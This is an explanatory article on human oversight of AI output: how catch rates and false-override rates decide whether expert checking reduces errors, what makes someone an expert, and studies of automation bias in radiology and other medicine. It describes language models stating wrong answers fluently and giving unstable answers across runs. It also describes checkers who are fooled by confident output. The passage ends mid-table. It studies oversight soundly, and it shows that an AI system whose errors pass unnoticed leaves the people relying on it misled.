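# Who counts as an expert for checking AI output, and what disputes over expertise do to human oversight

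## What does it mean to have an expert check an AI system's output?

Hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies use AI systems to read scans, draft contracts and score applicants, often on the understanding that a competent person will review the output before anyone acts on it. That person, the checker, can accept, change or reject the output. Examples include a radiologist who looks at a head scan that software has marked for bleeding and then writes the final report, and a lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted clause before it goes to a client.

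Checking single outputs is one form of human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, overrule or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at reducing the risks of using a system for a particular task, and they judge it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, signing a form achieves nothing unless it makes some harm less likely or less severe. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require oversight of high-risk systems. Johann Laux, who studies such rules at the University of Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the human is bad at the job.

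### Probabilistic outputs

Most AI systems that need a checker are probabilistic. Their outputs are estimates or samples from a distribution, so the same question can get different answers, and some outputs will be wrong even when the system is working properly. A pocket calculator, by contrast, gives the same sum every time, and a wrong sum means that it is broken.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be part of a word). The model computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the text is finished. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* explains that this random choice can lead to different text from the same prompt, even when the model and its settings stay the same.

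*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from everyday computer security. A user asked whether a website was safe because its address began with HTTPS. One reply from Claude Opus 4.7 explained that HTTPS guarantees an encrypted connection and a certificate that ties the site to its domain name. Another reply to the same question stated that HTTPS means encryption and nothing else. Both replies were well written, correctly warned that scam sites also use HTTPS, and scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

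Newer models have not removed the problem. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments with the same 70 prompts, five times on each of two days. One prompt concerned a requirement that glucose meter studies include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level. In two runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the same document but relied on different studies within it and gave opposite labels. In the other three runs that day, it answered "Cannot determine".

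A risk score is probabilistic in a different way. It may well return the same number each time for the same record, but that number is an estimate of how often patients like this one fall ill. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the patients flagged with the alarm set at a score of 25 later developed sepsis. Across all predictions made during a hospital stay, there were roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

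*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays and found that the model ranked patients well, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). But sepsis is rare, so even a good ranking puts many patients without it above the alert threshold. A clinician who gets an alert has to work out whether it is one of the 14 or 15 in a hundred that are correct, and cannot do so from the score alone.

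### Why a wrong answer can look right

People who do not know something often show it by being vague or hesitant, but language models give fewer such signs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn, but nothing about an answer like "15 June" marks it as a guess.

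Kalai and his colleagues trace these errors to how a model learns. The first stage of training fits the model to the patterns in a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout that text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can learn what a birthday looks like without learning whose is whose, and for each person 364 wrong dates are as well formed as the right one. Kalai and his colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

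Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise similar one that abstains when unsure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters add to the pressure because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and their preferences feed back into training. Errors of form, which any reader can see, become rare, but errors of fact remain and are stated as confidently as the true claims around them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews some evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but these help a checker only if the system displays them.

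Asking again can reveal a problem, as the three different birthdays do, but three identical ones would not have proved the date. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of how often repeated requests agree, cautions that a stable answer can still be wrong. In the security study by Kim and colleagues, Llama 4 gave consistent answers to 97.4% of the questions, the highest share of the five models, but had the lowest average quality.

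An expert who checks a single AI answer may find no flaw in it, even when the same model reaches the opposite conclusion on another run. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of 2024 the same 500 hard legal questions, twenty times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the model, the party it favored changed at least once on between 10.6% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert read pairs of answers that had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers just weighed the arguments differently.

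### The four assumptions

Organisations typically give the checking role to domain experts, people with knowledge and skill in the field that the output is about, or to people with special training in spotting AI failures, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of what has to be true of the human for this safeguard to be real. For expert checking, at least four things do:

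- Some people can tell right outputs from wrong ones.
- Whoever appoints the checker can identify those people beforehand, from a licence, a job title, a track record or a test.
- Those people agree with each other enough for their verdict to count. Otherwise the fate of an output depends on who happens to be on duty.
- They do check, case after case, including late in the day and after a long run of correct outputs.

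Each of these four assumptions can fail while the others hold. Laux's example of a failure to check is the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, who was streaming a television programme when the car hit and killed a pedestrian. The failure had nothing to do with the driver's eyesight or licence. On identifying the right people, he describes a company that gives its new overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, and then treats the instruction requirement as met. He says the person would have to be tested afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. Gaube and colleagues list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the questions that still need an answer. The following sections examine all four assumptions.

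### The catch rate and the false override rate

Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and the checker either accepts it or overrides it. A check then has four possible outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | The right answer stands | False override: a new error |
| AI output is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker detects and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly changes or rejects.

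The errors left after checking come from two places. Of the wrong outputs, a share 1 − *c* slips through, which makes *e*(1 − *c*) of all outputs. Of the right outputs, which are 1 − *e* of the total, the checker spoils a share *f*. The error rate after checking is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This assumes that a checker who catches an error also corrects it properly. That is automatic when the output is a yes or no, but a checker who spots a wrong date in a drafted text may replace it with another wrong date.

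Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a checker catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs. The checker misses 25 errors and adds 28.5 new ones (3% of 950), so the outputs contain 53.5 errors after the review, slightly more than the 50 they had before it.

Checking reduces errors only if the errors it removes outnumber those it adds:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

In the example there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false override rate, *f*. If *f* is 3%, the catch rate has to be above 57%. This threshold depends heavily on the AI system's accuracy.

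| AI error rate | Right outputs per wrong one | Catch rate needed when *f* is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | above 12% |
| 10% | 9 | above 27% |
| 5% | 19 | above 57% |
| 2% | 49 | no catch rate is high enough |

A checker who wrongly overrides 3% of the AI's correct outputs adds more errors than they remove once the AI's error rate falls below about 2.9%, even if they catch every mistake. So as an AI system improves, a checker whose skill stays the same can go from reducing errors to increasing them.

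The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer usually matters more than an unnecessary second scan. Leaving aside the checker's time, the check in the worked example prevents at least as much harm as it causes if a caught error would have done at least 1.14 times as much harm as a false override (28.5 divided by 25). That is a modest requirement in much of medicine, but knowing whether a given check meets it requires estimates of both rates.

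The number of times people override an AI system doesn't show whether their checking improves accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong outputs, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

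People who check an AI's output sometimes reject correct answers, and these false overrides can outnumber the errors they fix. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who had started out right kept their answer 80% of the time, but when the AI was right, people who had started out wrong switched only 34% of the time. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that in 100 cases, people corrected about 10 of the AI's 23 wrong answers and rejected about 14 of its 77 right ones in favor of a wrong answer. On average, the AI alone would therefore have done slightly better, although the balance varied by task.

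Those percentages, like many measures in this literature, cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the two agreed from the start. Those cases still matter when judging a safeguard, because a checker who makes the same mistake as the AI has missed an error. The catch rate defined above includes such misses.

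Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, lowers the catch rate. Telling checkers to be more suspicious is likely to raise both the catch rate and the rate at which they spoil right answers. Berger and colleagues distinguish between a person's general readiness to take advice and the ability to tell good advice from bad, and only improving that ability lets a checker catch more errors without spoiling more right answers.

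Measuring either rate also requires someone to decide which outputs were right. The reference standard is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score an AI system or a checker, and a panel of experts often supplies it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used the outcome of the real court case, and deliberately chose cases in which one appeal judge dissented. A lawyer who sided with the dissenting judge would therefore be marked wrong.

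## What makes someone an expert?

Organisations call their checkers experts, and researchers use the same word for the people who supply a reference standard. A hospital might use "expert" to mean someone with the right licence, someone with twenty years in the job, the colleague everyone asks about hard cases, someone who has scored well on a test, or someone who knows a problem from living with it. Often one person fits all of these descriptions, but when they fit different people, the hospital has to choose which description to use.

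### Credentials, experience, reputation, performance and local knowledge

A licence or degree is easy to verify, and it means established members of a profession once judged the holder competent. But an employer can't tell from it how well the holder performs now, or on tasks the exam left out. Years of practice give a person the chance to learn, but someone who rarely finds out about their mistakes may improve little.

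Colleagues see the work itself. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe how researchers identify expert fire captains by asking their peers. If colleagues say that a fire would have spread less had a particular captain been there, that captain counts as an expert in that fire service. Kahneman and Klein add that there must be evidence that the consensus reflects real success, even if nobody has quantified it.

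Demonstrated performance is the most direct standard of expertise. Chess ratings meet it because they depend on wins and losses against other rated players, but few professions keep such a record. Even courts, which examine experts closely, often proceed without one. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian case and found information about actual performance for only three. One of the three, a bloodstain analyst, had completed an assessment with a practical part. After classifying stains in the witness box, the analyst conceded that some earlier classifications in the case were wrong.

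Some people know a problem because they live or work close to it. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, describe a project in which social work students and community members labelled Twitter posts to help predict offline violence. The students had formal training, and community members had also trained them for the task, but the students still missed details of gang interactions that the community members recognised. But *Perceptions of Food Hypersensitivity Expertise on Social Media* notes that a person can know a great deal about one setting from life experience and little outside it.

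In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it without being able to do it oneself. People usually gain interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with a field's practitioners. A hospital manager who has spent years among radiologists might follow their arguments and ask good questions about a report, yet be unable to find a fracture on a scan.

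Someone with interactional expertise, who knows a specialty mainly through its language, might know enough to notice that the conclusion of an AI-written report doesn't follow from its findings. Relying on that person to check the findings themselves is risky. Language models are very good at producing the language of a field, so the checker could easily mistake a fluent report for a correct one.

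### How can an outsider recognise an expert?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. He defines an objective expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe, rightly or wrongly, to be an objective expert.

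Knowing more about a subject than most people do is not enough to make someone an expert. *What Do Experts Know* points out that not every undergraduate who has taken a chemistry course is a chemistry expert. Goldman excludes such students by requiring a substantial body of knowledge, though he admits that the threshold is vague. Someone checking AI output also needs to know something that the output got wrong, however much more they know than the public.

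Goldman also allows for a weaker sense of "expert", which covers people who know the evidence in a field, and what its leading figures think of that evidence, but are largely wrong about the main questions. A radiologist who knows every study of a disputed sign on a scan but still misreads the sign could be an expert in this sense, but a patient needs someone who reads it correctly. In later work Goldman moved towards defining experts by their function. On this view, according to *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, an expert has the capacity to help laypeople with their questions, where "help" implies success. That is close to the previous section's standard for oversight, which is whether the checking reduces harm.

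Whoever appoints a checker often doesn't know enough to judge the candidates' answers. Goldman calls this the novice's problem and discusses five kinds of evidence a novice could use when two experts disagree.

A novice can listen to two experts argue, but many of their claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

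A novice can count how many other experts agree. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory why the count can mislead. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both assert a claim H. The strength of this evidence is the probability that both would assert H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would assert it if it were false. That ratio splits into two parts:

When X asserts a hypothesis H and Y agrees, the strength of their combined evidence for H is the product of two likelihood ratios: [P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | H true) / P(Y agrees with X | H false)]. The first ratio is how many times more likely X is to assert H if H is true than if it is false. The second is how many times more likely Y is to agree with X if H is true than if it is false.

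Suppose X would assert H 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The left-hand part is then 9. If Y is just as reliable and reaches a view independently, the right-hand part is also 9, and the product is 81. But if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the right-hand part is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1. Y's agreement then adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of a thousand people like Y, whom Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors.

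The same calculation applies to a checker who signs off on AI output. A checker with catch rate *c* and false override rate *f* accepts a share 1 − *f* of the right outputs and 1 − *c* of the wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*). The checker in the earlier example catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs, so the ratio is 0.97/0.5, or 1.94, and the share of errors falls from 5% of all outputs to about 2.6% of accepted ones. If *c* equals *f*, the ratio is 1, and acceptance is no evidence that an output is right, whatever the checker's qualifications.

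Credentials and ratings by people whom Goldman calls meta-experts are a third kind of evidence, which he treats as a form of agreement. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider basic, so a mistake that a whole profession shares will not stop anyone from qualifying.

A novice can also look for interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence of this kind is often easy to get, but it is less useful when both experts have something to gain. An outsider will also struggle to detect a bias shared by a whole field.

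Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't predict an eclipse but can check someone else's prediction by watching from the right place on the right day. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repair worked. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. But track records are often unavailable. Goldman's example is a juror, who can't look up how often the rival witnesses have been right before. A hospital manager has much the same problem unless someone has counted the AI errors that each candidate caught and missed.

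### When does practice produce skill?

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein studied people whose intuitions are impressively good. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition but mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory.

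Skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning features with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

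By contrast, Kahneman and Klein doubt that traders can use public information to predict how a particular stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. Experience doesn't help where there is nothing to learn, and it can even mislead in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls wicked environments. His example is an early 20th-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

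Some philosophers are more sceptical. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. But according to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists, though it emerges only under certain conditions. Studies that find little expertise among stock pickers and studies that find it among neonatal nurses can therefore both be right.

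Those conditions can vary within a single job. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and listed livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots among those with real expertise, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges among those whose experienced members performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. They also warn that people struggle to tell where their own skill ends, so a candidate's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can do a particular task.

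### Does checking AI output meet these conditions?

The answer depends on the kind of output and on what the checker looks at. A scan contains cues to disease whether or not software has marked it, and radiologists can learn them. A paragraph written by a language model contains few cues to factual errors like the wrong birthdays in the previous section, so the checker has to consult a source document or a database. The cues a checker does learn may also go out of date when the system changes. Someone who discovers that one version often misreads tilted images can't assume that the next version will.

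Feedback is probably the harder condition to meet. A checker who accepts a wrong output may hear nothing about it, because the error comes to light months later, in another department, or never. They are even less likely to hear about a correct output they rejected, since it never reaches anyone who could act on it. Errors may also be too rare to learn from. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a person who reviews 50 a day sees about one error a day, and learns from it only if somebody finds it and reports back.

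Checking could even become a wicked environment. Suppose a hospital measures its software's accuracy against the final reports its radiologists sign. Every software error a radiologist accepts then counts as a correct answer, which inflates the measured accuracy and can lead the radiologist to trust the software more.

Other kinds of checking provide good feedback. A programmer who reviews AI-written code can often run it within minutes. A radiologist who disagrees with the software about a possible tumour may learn the result of a follow-up scan or biopsy, if the patient has one.

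Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to trusting intuition, which a checker doesn't always need. A lawyer who looks up every case cited in an AI-drafted brief doesn't need intuition about which ones are invented. But looking things up takes time, so an organisation that allows two minutes for each output is relying mostly on its checkers' intuition and needs to ask where they could have learned it.

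Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise algorithms by monitoring their performance and noticing when conditions change, but they caution that operators tend to become passive once an algorithm is in charge. This monitoring relies on results from many cases, so a statistician could do much of it without being able to judge any single output.

### Can one measure skill without knowing the right answers?

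A test of performance normally requires an answer key. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that does not. They argue that an expert has to do at least two things: tell different cases apart, and treat similar cases alike. Their index, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau or CWS index, is a ratio:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

In this invented example, four people rate the likelihood of pneumonia in the same three chest X-rays from 0 to 100. Later, they rate the images again without knowing they have seen them before. We can measure discrimination as the variance of a person's average ratings for the three images, and inconsistency as the variance between their two ratings of the same image.

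| | X-ray 1 | X-ray 2 | X-ray 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15, 25 | 45, 55 | 75, 85 | 900 | 50 | 18 |
| Ben | 0, 40 | 30, 70 | 60, 100 | 900 | 800 | 1.1 |
| Carla | 40, 50 | 45, 55 | 50, 60 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David | 75, 85 | 45, 55 | 15, 25 | 900 | 50 | 18 |

Anna's average ratings of the images are 20, 50 and 80, which are far apart, and her repeated ratings of a single image differ by only 10 points. Ben has the same averages, but his repeated ratings differ by 40 points. Carla is as consistent as Anna but hardly distinguishes between the images.

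Penalising inconsistency makes sense because inconsistency reduces accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, then compared each model with its clinician on new cases. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used roughly the same rule as the clinician but applied it the same way every time.

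David's ratings show the weakness of the index. He gives the highest ratings to the images that Anna rates lowest, yet both of them score 18. If patient 3 is the one with pneumonia, David is wrong even though his ratings are consistent and discriminate between the images. Someone who rated pneumonia purely by the size of the heart would make a less extreme version of his mistake, and would also separate the images reliably. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, call the index a coherence criterion, which means that it measures how well a person's judgments fit together, not whether they fit the facts. If software always gives the same image the same score and gives different images different scores, its inconsistency is zero and its ratio is infinite, even if the scores are useless.

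Since Weiss and Shanteau present the two properties as necessary for expertise, the index is better suited to ruling people out than to choosing among those who remain. A hospital could use it to identify Ben and Carla as unreliable before anyone has confirmed which patients had pneumonia, but would still need confirmed diagnoses to choose between Anna and David.

### How well does status track accuracy?

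If qualifications, experience and reputation were closely correlated with performance, an employer could safely use them instead of a test. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) checked whether they are, using responses from 123 people at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The workshops covered fields such as medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, and ecology, and the participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience.

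Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions on the meeting's topic. They then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers could obtain, for example from unpublished experiments or regulatory databases. They answered again after seeing each other's estimates and, in most cases, discussing them.

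Workshop participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of their own expertise had an overall correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, even though participants in some workshops mostly didn't know each other. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

Burgman and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between status and accuracy. They measured accuracy as distance from the truth, so a negative correlation means that people with higher status did better. The correlations ran from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. The researchers conclude that status can't identify the best performers and that the only way to find them is to test them.

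Still, status may well carry some information about accuracy. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, as one would expect if status helped a little, and their simple average is about −0.2. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, and in a group of 20 a correlation must exceed roughly 0.44 in size to be significant. A score based on five or ten questions also depends partly on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. But even the strongest correlation, −0.47, would account for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

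A later study of 76 people who estimated facts about the Great Barrier Reef had similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or employer. It found some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated, meaning that their stated uncertainty more closely matched how often they were right.

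People in both studies estimated quantities rather than reviewing someone else's answer, so the results can't settle whether senior people catch more AI errors, which researchers have tested separately. The studies do show that members of a group can agree on who its experts are, and rank themselves accordingly, even when that ranking is a poor predictor of who will be right.

### Whom do AI researchers call experts?

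Researchers who build AI systems rely on experts to label training data, supply the answers used for testing, and judge the finished systems. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 publications on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, to find out whom researchers meant by "expert" or "non-expert". Fifty-one of them contained no explicit definition.

When Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for expertise, it was mostly conventional. They recorded profession 31 times, education or certification 30 times, and work experience 20 times. These counts overlap and include cases where they inferred the basis from details of the study. For instance, one publication described the three graduate students and one undergraduate who tried out its system as experts in biology. For 29 publications, Díaz and Smith couldn't work out any definition of expertise.

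Díaz and Smith searched only for papers with terms such as "domain expert" or "human expert" in the title, so their counts may not hold for machine learning in general. But researchers who mention experts in a title presumably take more care than most over who those experts are.

Claims about accuracy are hard to interpret when "expert" is left undefined. If a developer reports that a system agrees with experts 95% of the time, a hospital needs to know whether those experts were specialists or students. Tests that compare a checker's answers with a reference standard written by experts also depend on how those experts were chosen. Díaz and Smith recommend that researchers state their criteria for choosing experts and what they wanted from them. They also warn against what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing, in which people who are competent in one field pass judgment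 in another where they are not.

### Who should check an AI reading of a chest X-ray?

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department late at night after a fall. A radiographer, who operates the X-ray machine, takes an image of his chest while he lies on his back. AI software marks the image as normal, but the man has a slightly collapsed lung.

If the hospital goes by credentials, it will ask a thoracic radiologist, a doctor who specialises in chest images. Colleagues would probably name the same person. The radiologist has contributory expertise in reading them and has seen many collapsed lungs that later scans confirmed, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions give some reason to trust a quick impression. That reason is weaker if the radiologist seldom learns what happened to patients whose images looked normal.

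The emergency physician reads fewer X-rays but has examined the man, and knows that he is short of breath and has pain on his left side, neither of which the image shows. This knowledge of a particular patient and place is a good reason to doubt the word "normal". The physician may also get feedback within hours if the man's breathing gets worse.

If the hospital went by years of practice, it might choose the radiographer, who has been taking chest X-rays for 25 years. The radiographer knows that the man was lying flat. In that position, escaped air tends to collect at the front and base of the chest, so someone who looks mainly at the top of the lungs can easily miss a collapsed lung. But recognising the faint signs of a collapsed lung is a different skill from taking X-rays, and experience of one doesn't guarantee the other.

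The hospital could instead give all three of them, and anyone else who is interested, a set of past X-rays with the software's readings, then count how many of its mistakes each person catches and how many correct readings they wrongly change. A trainee whom nobody would have nominated might score best. The scores would also depend on how the hospital designed the test. The radiologist would have an advantage if the test included only images. Adding each patient's symptoms could help the physician, and adding a note on how the patient was positioned would give everyone information that the radiographer had firsthand on the night of the fall.

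## Do more experienced people catch more AI errors?

In experiments where an AI system gives doctors wrong advice, more experienced doctors usually catch more of the errors. But they often miss at least half, and experience poorly predicts how much a doctor gains from AI overall.

These experiments test how well people review someone else's answer, unlike the workshops in Australia and New Zealand, where people estimated quantities. Researchers show doctors cases with known diagnoses, each with a suggestion, and deliberately make some of the suggestions wrong. They can then count how often the doctors reach the right diagnosis anyway.

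### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. The radiologists put each mammogram into a BI-RADS category, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system suggested the right category for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but the wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

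When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. Those rates correspond to roughly two, three, and five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions.

These results give each group's catch rate and false override rate. With an AI error rate of 30% (12 out of 40), the formula from the first section gives the errors left after checking.

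| Radiologists | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Experience made a large difference to the catch rate and very little to the false override rate. Even so, the very experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions by only about one percentage point, and the other two groups made them worse. If the suggestions had been wrong 5% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, even the very experienced group would have been wrong in about 19% of cases.

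Some of those errors may have been harmless. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors, scores BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean the finding is benign. By that standard, a radiologist who changes a correct 1 to a 2 does no harm.

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on a measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced colleagues but was surprised that they also affected the most experienced.

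Dratsch and colleagues report no readings without AI, so their results can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares nine readers' assessments of brain scans with and without AI. In some cases, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

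Without AI, the three experience groups did almost equally well on these scans. The inexperienced readers rated them unremarkable 19 times out of 30, the moderately experienced 18 times and the very experienced 19 times. With the false marks, those numbers fell to 7 for the inexperienced and 14 for the moderately experienced, but stayed at 19 for the very experienced. Since the groups were almost equal without AI, the difference seems to come from how they responded to the advice, although nine people are too few to say much about radiologists in general.

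### Are specialists harder to mislead?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

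The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. A senior doctor who says they are sceptical of AI may follow it as readily as anyone else.

The radiologists got more of the wrong-advice cases right than the other doctors did, because they were more accurate to begin with. But they may be no harder to mislead. They performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better.

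| | Got both wrong-advice cases right | Got neither right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 28% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 17% | 42% |

The remaining participants got one of the two right, so the average catch rate was about 50% for the radiologists and 38% for the others.

The 28% of radiologists who caught both errors may be no better at checking than the 28% who caught neither. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each error, about a quarter would catch both and about a quarter would catch neither by luck alone. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, but a real relationship would have been hard to find with only two errors per person.

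Wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A checker who knows to look there can catch the error even without doubting the AI.

### Do experienced doctors resist the advice, or just know more?

An experienced doctor might catch more AI errors because they are better at recognising the disease themselves, or because they are more willing to stick to a right answer when the AI disagrees. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each doctor would have said without AI.

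In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues tested 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. The participants diagnosed ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums, then immediately reviewed the same photographs again in a different order, this time with diagnoses from an invented AI system. The system was wrong on three photographs.

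| Clinical experience | Accuracy on the 3 photographs where the AI was wrong: without AI, then with it | Accuracy on the 18 where it was right: without AI, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35%, 17% | 69%, 83% |
| 5 years or less | 40%, 24% | 64%, 81% |
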